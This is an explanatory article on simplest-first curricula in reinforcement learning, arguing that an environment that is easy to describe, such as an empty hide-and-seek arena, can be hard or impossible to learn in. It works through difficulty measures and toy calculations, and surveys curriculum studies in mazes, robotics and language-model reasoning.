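# Simplest-first curricula in reinforcement learning, and when the simplest environment is the hardest to learn in

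## Training environments and the rule of starting simple

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever earned more reward. The people running the training choose which version of the environment the agent meets first, and they often start with the simplest one they can build, such as an empty room or a small board with only pawns on it. They add complexity as the agent improves. This is called a simplest-first curriculum. It rests on the assumption that an environment with little in it is also easy to learn in, which looks doubtful for some environments.

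### An agent in a maze

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, trained agents in small mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, where each tile holds a block, the goal, the agent or nothing. The agent sees only the five-by-five patch of tiles in front of it, according to Jiang's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). It has 250 steps to find the goal.

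One attempt, from the first step until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps, is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or more often into a probability for each possible action; in this case a neural network does the computing. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the aim of training is to make the average return as high as possible. The maze offers only one reward. An agent that arrives after T steps gets 1 − T/250, so a route of 50 steps earns 0.8 and a route of 200 steps earns 0.2. An agent that never arrives gets 0. (Jiang's version of the formula is 1 − 0.9(T/250), which leaves a little even for an arrival on the last step.)

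The agent is never told which way to turn, so it has to learn from the returns it receives. In the simplest of the policy gradient methods, a widely used family of learning algorithms, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The change to the network is an average of terms of the form R × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the adjustment to the network that would make that action more likely, and R is the return from that point on. If every episode in the batch failed, every R is 0, so the average is 0 and the policy doesn't change, even if some episodes ended close to the goal. Refined versions first subtract a prediction of the return, but this doesn't help, because when all outcomes are the same, the data contain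 no information about which turns were good.

So the agent first has to find the goal by chance. Exploration means trying actions other than the best one known so far, and the standard methods rely on randomness. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the usual ones: picking a random action with some small probability ε, adding random noise to the chosen action, or drawing the action from the policy's own probabilities. The paper adds that an agent cannot act at random throughout, because random steps seldom lead far from the start and the agent needs what it has already learned to get back to promising places and explore from there.

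A reward is sparse when it comes only on rare events, so an agent learns nothing from most early attempts. A dense reward comes at many steps, such as a reward for each bit of forward movement in a walking task. The effect of sparsity is easy to calculate for a simple corridor, which *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses as an illustration. The corridor has N positions in a row. At each position, one action leads onward and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the last position. An agent that chooses at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2^(N−1), so each extra position doubles the average number of episodes needed to reach it. With 10 positions, the agent succeeds in one episode in 512; with 20, one in 524,288; and with 30, about one in 537 million.

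A real maze is more forgiving because a wrong turn wastes time without ending the attempt, but a learner can still fail completely. In the maze experiment in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020), which gave a reward only at the goal, none of the comparison agents reached the goal during training. The paper's own agent, which did reach it, started with previously learned movement skills and a learned tendency to try the useful ones.

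An opponent that is too strong can cause the same problem as long distances. Jaeger and Geiger describe a chess beginner that plays only against a program of grandmaster strength, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The beginner loses every game and always gets −1, so it can't tell from the results when it has found a better move.

### Levels and curricula

The maze is a family of mazes, because a designer can move the blocks and the goal. These choices are the design settings. In a robotics simulator they might include friction, and in a hide-and-seek game they might include the wall positions and the numbers of boxes and agents. Each complete set of choices gives one level, which is a concrete instance of the environment. An entity is any separate, countable thing in a level, such as an agent, box, ramp, wall or landmark. The target task is the level or set of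 levels on which the agent must finally do well. For the maze agents, it was a collection of mazes they had not seen in training, many of them drawn by people.

A curriculum is a rule that decides which levels an agent trains on, and in what order. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally as a graph whose arrows mark which experience should come before which, with every path ending at the target task. In practice, most curricula are plain lists of tasks, and people have written most of them by hand. Some fix the order before training starts, while others use the agent's progress to decide what comes next.

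*Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) lists several things a curriculum can vary, including goals and rewards, but the level, the starting position and the opponents matter most here. The obvious method is to vary the level, with easy mazes first and hard mazes later. The trainer can also keep the maze the same and vary the starting position, placing the agent beside the goal, letting it succeed, and then moving the start further back. This makes the first task easy and works especially well with sparse rewards. Where agents compete, the trainer can vary the opponents. From the learner's side, another player is part of how the world responds to its actions, so a new opponent amounts to a new task.

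Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is then about as strong as the agent, so the agent wins some games and loses others, and the task gets harder as the agent improves. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, the first to play competitively with human experts, learned this way.

An autocurriculum is a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for each other without a designer. One player finds a strategy that wins, which leaves the other with a new problem, and the answer to that problem becomes the next one for the first player. The term comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. (Jiang uses it more loosely, for any curriculum that a program generates.)

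Leibo and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. If one person plays alone on the 19 by 19 grid and tries to enclose as much territory as possible with black stones, the best plan is to line the edge of the board. Once the player finds that plan, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones creates a game that people have studied for millennia. But an opponent does not guarantee progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so the players can cycle through the same strategies forever. Self-play can cycle in the same way when an agent forgets how to beat its older versions, which is why successful systems usually keep a varied pool of past opponents.

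The basic way to test whether a curriculum has helped is to compare an agent trained with it to one trained on the target task from scratch. One can compare how soon each agent reaches some threshold, how well each does at the start, or how well each does in the end. Narvekar and colleagues stress that the result can depend on whether the time spent on earlier tasks counts. Suppose one agent needs one million steps on the target task after two million steps of preparation, and another needs three million steps with no preparation. The first is three times as fast on the target task alone, but the two are level when all training is counted. A badly chosen early task can also do harm, usually called negative transfer, because habits that worked there may get in the way later.

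### The case for starting simple

A simplest-first curriculum starts from the level with the fewest entities or the least structure and adds to it. Narvekar and colleagues open with the example of Quick Chess, a game made for children. The first game uses a 5 by 5 board with only pawns, and the player learns how they move, capture and get promoted. The second adds the king, which the player must learn to keep safe. Later games add more pieces and use bigger boards until the player is playing full chess. Summarizing early research on machines, Narvekar and colleagues write that "starting small and simple" and then raising the difficulty can speed up learning and improve final performance.

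The maze shows why this should work. In an empty room no wall blocks the way and the path to the goal is short, so an agent that wanders at random will sometimes reach it. The formula above implies that learning cannot begin without such early successes. Although the reward still comes only at the goal, many more episodes now end with one, so the feedback is in effect denser. Since quick arrivals earn more reward than slow ones, the agent can also start to tell a good route from a poor one. Once it heads straight for a goal that it can see, it only has to learn the detour when a level adds one wall. It reaches parts of the harder level that a beginner would hardly ever see, which is the main benefit that Jaeger and Geiger claim for curricula in gathering data.

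The rule is also practical, because a designer can count the blocks in a maze before any training, whereas finding out which tasks are hard for a given agent requires training runs. Some programs that generate practice tasks rely on such design settings. For example, task simplification, a method in the survey by Narvekar and colleagues, makes the target task simpler by changing settings such as the size of the board or the number of pawns.

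An older way to choose an easy starting task is to judge how hard it is to perform, rather than count its parts. Portelas and colleagues trace the idea of a machine curriculum to work from 1985 on a cart that must balance a pole. The number of parts stayed the same throughout training, which began with long, light poles because they were easier to balance and moved towards shorter, heavier ones.

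### The remark about hide-and-seek

The maze agents described above come from a study of a curriculum method called ACCEL ("Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels"). In the maze, ACCEL starts from empty rooms and keeps making small changes to levels where the agent still has much to gain. This is a clear case of starting simple, but in discussing the method's limits, Parker-Holder and colleagues write that beginning with the simplest base case, such as an empty room, "may not always be possible in practice". They add that in some settings "simple levels for agents may be more complex in design", and give a hide-and-seek game as the example.

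They don't explain the example further, but they probably mean that a hider in an empty arena has nothing to get behind. If the seeker can see the whole floor, the hider loses whatever it does. Like the chess beginner facing the grandmaster, it gets the same bad result every time and has nothing to learn from. Adding a wall or a few boxes makes the level take longer to describe, but it gives the hider something it can do. Go without an opponent has the opposite problem because it is so easy that the player soon has nothing left to learn.

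The remark is plausible, but Parker-Holder and colleagues make it in passing and give no evidence for it. They ran their experiments on small grids with lava tiles, on mazes, and on a two-legged walker crossing rough ground, all of which involve one learner, no opponent, and no hiding. They also cite no other study to support the remark, and they hedge it with "may".

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes agents trained by self-play to play hide-and-seek. It is an open question what such agents learn when the arena has little in it. It is also an open question whether hide-and-seek is an unusual case or a common one. If it is common, a designer who starts with the emptiest level may often be starting with a hard one.

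## Simple to describe and easy to learn are different things

A designer who calls an empty arena simple usually means that it is easy to describe. Learning difficulty is how much experience a given learner needs before it does well on a level. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures it as the number of steps of play after which an algorithm has at least an even chance of having found the best policy, and estimates that number by taking the median over several runs. The number is known only after training, so designers and curriculum programs use other quantities as stand-ins. Five are common, and they can rank the same levels quite differently.

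### Five measures of a level

Design complexity is how much information it takes to specify a level, and it is usually approximated by counting the level's entities. The count is the same whether the agent is a novice or an expert. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* also reports the length of the path to the goal in its mazes, which can be short even when there are many blocks. Forty blocks piled in a corner may leave the path unchanged, while three in the right place force a long detour.

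The complexity of the best policy is how long a description of what the agent should do has to be. A simple world can require a very complicated policy, as Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) prove with an artificial example in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state of their world is a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step shifts the digits one place to the left, and the agent earns a point whenever the leading digit is 1. One of the agent's two actions also flips a digit about H places down, where H is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still matter. The best policy is to look at digit H + 1 and flip it if it is 0, so that it earns a point when it reaches the front. A graph of either action's effect has at most three straight pieces. A graph of the best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 for H = 10, and even a policy that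 earns 92% of the best reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. Dong and colleagues add that a complicated world can also have a simple best policy, when most of that world doesn't affect the reward.

The beginner's chance is the probability that an agent acting at random succeeds, estimated by running such an agent many times and counting its successes. It can be tiny even when the best policy is trivial. In the corridor described earlier, the best policy is "always go onward", yet a random agent almost never reaches the end. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result about the gradient the agent learns from. In its example, the best policy always picks the same action, but if the agent starts out giving that action a probability below a quarter, the gradient for a long task of length H is at most (1/3)^(H/4).

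There is decent evidence that learning difficulty is related to the returns from random play. Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 environments from standard benchmarks, including Atari games and small grid worlds, and calculated the exact expected return from playing randomly after each possible action. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the highest such return is optimal. PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

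But "acting at random" can mean more than one thing. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) fills a small neural network with random weights, lets it play, and measures difficulty by the share of such networks that do acceptably. If "onward" is the same button at every position of the corridor, a network that ignores its position and always presses one button has an even chance of finishing. Scores based on random networks can also misrank how hard tasks are to learn. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) compared robot arms that had to reach a target. An arm with one link learned faster than a two-link arm of the same total length. A published score based on how strongly the return depends on the random weights ranked the arms correctly with sparse rewards, but with dense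 rewards it ranked the two-link arm as easier. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that this error comes from sampling only untrained networks, since training moves a learner into regions that random weights seldom reach.

An agent's regret on a level is the average return of the best possible policy minus the agent's current average return, or V(best) − V(agent). If each attempt either succeeds or fails, regret is p* − p, where p is the agent's success rate and p* is the highest success rate any policy could reach. Regret falls as the agent improves. Training programs have to estimate regret because nobody knows p* for most levels.

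Learnability is p(1−p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a level. It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, interpret p as how often the agent gets a good attempt to learn from and 1−p as how much room it has left to improve. The formula can be derived for a level with two actions, one right and one wrong, where the agent picks the right one with probability p. When it picks the right action, the simple policy gradient rule raises its preference for that action by η(1−p), where η is the step size, and lowers its preference for the other by the same amount. When it picks the wrong one, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. On average, the two preferences move by a total of 2ηp(1−p). Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum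 for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a version of this and propose the more general score p(p* − p), where p* is the optimal policy's chance of success. This score is the agent's chance of success times its regret.

The four small levels below show how much these measures can differ. The figures are for a beginner that acts at random. In the lamp room, one of two levers gives a reward, and an arbitrary list sets which lever it is for each pattern of ten lamps. In the two-door room, a hider wins by getting a box into each doorway.

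| Level | Entities besides the agent | Best policy | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 20 positions | 1 (the goal) | always go onward | 0.000002 | 1.00 | 0.000002 |
| Two doors, no boxes | 2 | any policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two doors, eight boxes | 10 | a box into each doorway | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Two levers, ten lamps | 12 | a list of 1,024 cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

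The corridor has the fewest entities and the highest regret, and a beginner almost never gets through it. The lamp room has the most entities and by far the longest policy, but a beginner wins half the time and gets useful feedback from the first episode. The lamp room may still take a long time to master, because there are 1,024 cases to get right. Learnability measures how much an agent can learn in the next few episodes, and it does not reliably predict how long full training will take.

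### Three ways a level can fail to teach

A level may teach nothing because the agent has already solved it. It may be out of reach, meaning that some policy succeeds but the agent almost never succeeds by chance. Or it may be impossible, with no policy able to do well.

Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, give an extreme example of a solved level. Agents must cover a fixed set of landmarks. With unlimited agents, random wandering already covers every landmark, so the return is at its maximum and the gradient is zero.

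A policy gradient learner learns almost nothing from levels that are solved, out of reach or impossible, because nearly every attempt at such a level earns the same return. For the maze agent that never finds the goal, that return is zero. If every attempt instead earns some other constant c, the expected update is c times the average of ∇ log π(a | s), which is zero because the action probabilities must always add up to 1. A finite batch would still change the policy randomly, unless the algorithm first subtracts the average return, which makes every term exactly zero.

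*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) extends this to returns that vary a little. The gradient is the average of (R − μ)∇ log π, where μ is the mean return. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the return times the maximum length of ∇ log π. The gradient therefore has to shrink as the returns become more similar.

In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) calculate how often a mathematics question gives a language model nothing to learn from. Their training algorithm samples n answers to each question and compares each answer with the group's average. If the model answers correctly with probability p, all n answers are right or all are wrong with probability p^n + (1−p)^n, and the question then contributes nothing. With their groups of 16, this almost never happens when the model's success rate is 50%, but it happens 44% of the time at a success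 rate of 5% and 85% of the time at 1%. They also show that the gradient is at most a constant times √(p(1−p)). The square root appears because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the reward, but this bound is still largest at p = 1/2.

These results only set upper limits, so varying returns do not guarantee that there is anything to learn. If a level's reward depends on a coin toss, p stays at one half and p(1−p) stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. The general score of Tzannetos and colleagues, p(p* − p), is correctly zero in this case because p* is also one half. Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to levels without such randomness.

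Choosing levels by regret has a similar problem. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent only has time to try one side. The best policy for each maze always succeeds there, but no single policy can do well on both, so some regret remains however long the agent trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program that always picks the levels with the highest regret can get stuck on levels like these, and learning stagnates. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also warns that high-regret levels may not help learning at all.

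People often use "hard" both for levels the agent can't solve yet and for levels that are impossible. *TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for curriculum methods, describes sets of tasks whose difficulty ranges "from trivial to unfeasible", which puts impossible tasks on the same scale as difficult ones. According to *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in earlier tests on this benchmark curricula did substantially better than random choice in two settings, one where large obstacles make most tasks infeasible and one where most tasks are trivial. That makes sense, since random choice would spend most of its episodes there on levels where the agent learns nothing.

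An agent may fail at a level because the level is unsolvable. Some training programs look for the levels where the agent does worst, and Rutherford and colleagues note that these programs often generate unsolvable ones. In a robot navigation task, they tried scoring levels by the agent's failure rate, 1−p. This worked well when the program could choose only solvable levels, but badly when the pool included unsolvable ones, because those had the highest failure rate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix bugs in real software. The company audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. About a sixth of the whole benchmark therefore looked hard partly because its tests were faulty.

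Repeated failure doesn't show whether a level is impossible or just out of the agent's reach. After 1,000 failures in a row, one can be fairly confident that the agent's success rate is below 0.3%, but that could be true of either a long corridor or a goal walled in on all sides. A single success by anyone, including a human player, proves that the level is possible. Proving it impossible requires analyzing the level itself, for example by searching exhaustively for a path. The distinction matters because an easier starting point or a denser reward can help with a level that is out of reach, but an impossible level needs a different design.

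### A room with two doors

A toy calculation shows how the simplest level can be the impossible one. A hider is in a room with two doors and b boxes, and a seeker will come in through any open door. One box is enough to block a door. The hider at first pushes the boxes at random, and each box independently ends up in the left doorway with probability a, in the right doorway with probability a, and otherwise somewhere that blocks neither door.

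The left doorway stays open if every box misses it, which has probability (1−a)^b, and the same goes for the right. Adding the two counts the cases where both stay open twice, so one has to subtract (1−2a)^b. What remains is the chance that both doors end up shut:

1 − 2(1−a)^b + (1−2a)^b

With a = 0.05, the chance is 0.5% for two boxes and rises as boxes are added. In the last column of the table, the agent must instead lock every box in the room, and random play locks any given box with probability 0.05.

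| Boxes | Random play shuts both doors | Random play locks every box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | always |
| 1 | never | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1 in 400 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 8 | 10.4% | 1 in 25.6 billion |

When the goal is to shut the doors, the task gets easier as boxes are added. It is impossible with no boxes or only one. With two boxes the hider can win, but a random hider would have no wins in 92% of batches of 16 episodes. With eight boxes that falls to 17%. Learnability peaks at 24 boxes, where a random hider wins about half the time. At 100 boxes it wins 99% of the time and has almost nothing left to learn.

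Selecting levels by regret favours the barest room that can be won, which has two boxes, while selecting by learnability favours one with 24. Regret is 0 with one box, because even a perfect hider loses, and jumps to 0.995 with two, its highest value in the series. ACCEL, the level-editing method introduced earlier, relies on the assumption that small edits to a level change its regret only a little, but here adding one box changes it by almost the full range.

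When the goal is to lock every box, the order of difficulty reverses, even though the rooms, boxes and entity counts are the same. The empty room needs no work, and each added box makes success 20 times rarer. If a designer starts with no boxes and adds them one by one, the curriculum runs from easy to hard for locking, but for shutting the doors it begins with two rooms where nobody can win.

### Means and requirements

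When the hider wants the doors shut, a box makes a win possible or adds another way to win. When the agent has to lock every box, each one is a further thing that must go right. Entities that help the agent win lower the difficulty, at least at first, while those that add requirements raise it, and counting entities doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

One way to test whether part of an environment helps learning is to remove it and train again. Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, did this with the walls of a bin. A simulated robot with a simple two-fingered gripper had to grasp a large flat object from the side, but the surface under the object blocked the gripper. In the bin, the robot learned to push the object against a wall, tip it up and then grasp it, reaching a 100% success rate within 4,000 episodes. When Zhou and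 Held simplified the scene by removing the walls and trained again, the success rate was 0%, and the robot pushed the object off the table. Sparse reward doesn't explain the failure, since the reward depended on the distance to the right grasp throughout. It is less clear whether the task was impossible without walls or the robot just failed to learn it. A solution may exist, since Zhou and Held mention earlier robots that slid an object to the edge of a table to grasp it.

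In a maze, a wall is usually a requirement, because it forces a detour. Walls are not inherently a help or a hindrance, so the designer has to consider how they affect the particular task. A task can also have requirements that must be met in a particular order. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* describes a test called Sequential Lock, in which agents must lock four boxes in a fixed order they have not seen before. An agent that reliably locked all four in random order would get the order right only one time in 24.

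Many entities are both tools and clutter. Suppose that each box in the two-door room can also end up in the hider's way, again with probability 0.05, and that the hider now wins only if both doors are shut and no box is in its way. If c is the new probability, the hider's chance of winning is (1−c)^b − 2(1−a−c)^b + (1−2a−c)^b. This is 0.5% for two boxes and 7.5% for eight, peaks at about 15% for 21, and falls back to 7% for 48. Whether another box is a tool or clutter therefore depends on how many there already are. The hider can't win without the first two, the next 19 help on balance, and each one after that does more harm than good.

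A tool can lengthen an agent's search for a reward even when the level can't be solved without it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that with A possible actions and T steps there are A^T sequences of actions, and if only one of them earns a reward, a learner may have to try nearly all of them. Suppose an agent can move in four directions, and adding a box gives it a fifth action, grabbing. Over ten steps, the number of sequences rises from about 1 million to nearly 10 million. The agent may therefore fail to solve a level even though the box has made it solvable.

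In a game with two sides, how easy a room is also depends on whose success we measure. Every box that helps the hider shut a door makes the room easier for the hider and harder for the seeker. Learnability, scored as p(1−p) where p is a player's probability of winning, is the same for both, because the seeker wins with probability 1−p if the hider wins with probability p. By that score, the same room is best for both to learn in, and in the original version of the toy game it has about 24 boxes.

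## When easy-to-hard order helps a single learner

A curriculum determines which levels a learner trains on and when. To test the effect of order alone, an experimenter must give two learners the same levels in the same amounts and change only the sequence. If the results differ, the order has acted as an inductive bias, which is anything besides the training data that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. Most such tests involve one learner and no opponent, and many use supervised learning, where the learner gets the correct answer to every example, instead of reinforcement learning.

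### Why order could matter

Easy levels give an agent the early successes it needs to learn when rewards are sparse. This is a strong reason to start with easy levels in reinforcement learning but a weak one in supervised learning, where the learner gets a correction even when its guess is far off.

Starting with easy problems might also help a neural network find a better solution. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other, in small steps that each reduce the error a little. The error is like a landscape with many valleys, and small steps lead to the bottom of a nearby one. A simplified problem may have a smoother landscape with fewer valleys, so a network that trains on it first may start the full problem close to a good valley. This only works if the two problems have their good valleys in roughly the same place.

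A learner that starts on easy tasks may pick up a shortcut that fails on harder ones. In an empty room, heading straight for the goal is a perfect policy, and practice makes the agent less and less likely to try anything else. If a wall then requires three sideways moves in a row, and the agent makes a sideways move only 1% of the time, it will find the detour on average once in a million tries, compared with once in 64 for a beginner that picks among four moves at random.

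Training on hard levels can also make a network forget what it learned on easy ones, because the network uses the same weights for every level.

Early training can also leave a network less able to change. In older networks, each unit's output s lies between 0 and 1, and the correction that passes back through the unit is proportional to s(1−s). This factor falls from 0.25 at an output of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99, so once training has pushed the output that high, the same error changes the weights behind the unit about 1/25 as much. Modern networks mostly use other kinds of units, but early training still has lasting effects. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase went on too long, the network stayed worse than normal even after long training on sharp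 pictures. Blurred pictures contain less detail, so this was in effect a simplest-first curriculum that moved on too late. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) found that agents can overfit to their first experiences, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved their results.

### The dispute over starting small

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman made the best-known early case for starting simple in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a sentence. Such a network reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with about two dozen words. Some were as short as "boy chases dogs". Others contained clauses, such as "boy who dogs chase sees girl", where the network has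 to remember across three words that "boy" is singular and needs "sees".

When Elman trained the network on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, it failed to master the grammar. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps. It also succeeded when he kept the full mixture throughout but limited the network's memory, wiping it after every third or fourth word at first and less often later. Elman argued that a short memory hides the structure of long sentences and leaves only simple patterns, such as agreement between neighbouring words, which the network can build on later.

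Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the same kind of network on a series of artificial languages, made increasingly like English by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. Networks trained on the full language from the start learned it well, and starting small became a handicap as the languages became more English-like. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's failures came from training settings such as very small starting weights. They also argued that a recurrent network learns short-range patterns first regardless of its input, so the input doesn't need to be staged, and that holding back complex sentences only removes useful clues, such as a verb whose meaning shows which distant noun it belongs to.

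Both sides defined "easy" by design, as sentences without inner clauses, so they disagreed about the effect of the order. A curriculum can look necessary just because the experimenter set up direct training badly, so it is worth checking the baseline closely in any study of this kind.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the idea its modern name. In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart after practising on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Again, the researchers chose which examples counted as easy, here the regular shapes because they vary less. Networks trained for 256 passes through the data did best when they spent the first half on the regular shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the extra pictures alone do not explain the gain. Bengio and colleagues attributed it to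 the simpler problem's smoother loss landscape.

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) tried thousands of orderings on image classifiers. They measured each picture's difficulty mainly by how readily other networks had learned it. Their curricula began with a small part of the data and added more, taking the pictures easiest first, hardest first or in random order. On standard data sets, random order did as well as the others, so any benefit came from the growing data set. Easy-first order helped when training time was short or many pictures had wrong labels. The second case makes sense because wrongly labelled pictures are hard to learn, so an easy-first curriculum postpones them.

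### Getting started on tasks a model cannot do

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained small models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. They sorted the problems into four levels, from trivial to hard. For three tasks, they based the levels on plan length in Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks; on how many numbers are given in Countdown, which asks the model to combine them to reach a target; and on published difficulty labels in MATH, a collection of competition problems.

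In Blocksworld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve hard problems only when its training also included trivial ones. It solved no hard problems before training, and none after training on hard problems alone. Adding medium and easy problems raised its scores on those levels to 16% and 56%, but its score on hard problems stayed at zero. Adding trivial problems to the mix raised that score to 21%. In Countdown, the same model solved 0.1% of hard problems before training and 18% after training on hard problems alone, the same as after training on all four levels mixed. This suggests that even a tiny initial success rate can be enough for learning to start, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

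Parashar and colleagues then compared schedules that use all four levels. The table gives the percentage of hard problems the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after training.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels mixed evenly throughout | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Four separate stages, easiest first | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Gradual cosine shift | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
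| Moving peak, fast and wide | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Moving peak, medium | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Moving peak, slow and narrow | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

(Another of the paper's tables puts the even mix at 26.3 in Blocksworld.)

The cosine schedule starts with half of the training on trivial problems and none on hard ones, and ends with those shares reversed. Over the whole run, its formula gives each level a quarter of the training, the same as the even mix, so the two differ only in order. Putting the easy problems first worked badly in Blocksworld. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 39% of the hard Blocksworld problems after even mixing, but after the cosine schedule it solved every trivial problem and none at the other levels. On MATH, the cosine schedule did slightly better than even mixing for the smaller model and much better for the larger one, which solved 34% of the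 hard problems instead of 22%.

Parashar and colleagues blame overexposure to easy tasks, which can teach a model to give short answers that skip the reasoning. This fits the larger model's results after training in four separate stages. It too finished with 100% on trivial Blocksworld problems and 0% on all the others, although the last stage contained only hard problems. Once a model has settled on a shortcut that always fails at the next level, it can't learn that level.

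The moving-peak schedules concentrate on one difficulty level at a time and spread the rest of the training over neighbouring levels. The fast version centres on medium problems after 20% of the run, and the slow one after 58%. The fast version also mixes levels more, giving a level next to the peak 41% as much training as the peak, while the slow version gives it almost none. It is therefore unclear whether the speed or the mixing helped on Blocksworld.

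Parashar and colleagues report that this method beats the alternatives, but they use the best of its three versions for each task. The best version for Blocksworld barely beat an even mix in Countdown, and the best version for Countdown did worse than an even mix in Blocksworld, so someone with a new task would not know which to pick.

For two other sets of mathematics questions, Parashar and colleagues measured difficulty by having the untrained model answer each question 20 times, then divided the questions into four groups by error rate. On grade-school word problems, the best easy-to-hard schedule reached 78.7% overall, compared with 77.1% for even mixing. On a multiple-choice algebra set, it reached 66.1%, compared with 63.3% for even mixing. Even with difficulty measured this way, training in four separate stages reached only 58.6% on the algebra set.

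### Order when the model already has a foothold

Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (May 2026). They generated stories in which people give, lend, sell and swap objects, with questions such as who ends up owning the red ball. Difficulty was again set by design, this time along two dimensions. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question. Complexity is roughly the number of entities. The lowest level has 5 to 8 people and one object changing hands, and the highest has 18 to 25 people, five objects and more swaps. Most of these questions concern a single object, so the extra people, objects and swaps are mostly irrelevant to the answer.

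Zhu and colleagues took a small model, with 107 million parameters, that had already been trained on short stories with few people. They then gave it 220,000 reinforcement learning tasks, either mixed evenly or in three stages. Even mixing beat easy-to-hard order by 3.7 percentage points when the stages followed complexity and by 6.1 when they followed depth. It beat hard-to-easy order by 2.0 and 4.3 points respectively, so easy-to-hard order came last. Dividing the training into more stages made easy-to-hard order even worse.

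Forgetting explains much of this. The model ended up strongest on the stories it had practised last, which were the hard ones after easy-to-hard training and the easy ones after hard-to-easy training. When Zhu and colleagues used stories from earlier stages for 20% of the later stages, performance recovered mainly on the easier stories.

This model also had little need for easy levels to get started. It already gave a correct answer with correct reasoning in 42% of first attempts on stories with five relevant events at the third level of complexity, though its earlier training had included neither that many events nor that much complexity. However, the comparison used only one training run per schedule, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as reliable. They also did not repeat the comparison with larger models.

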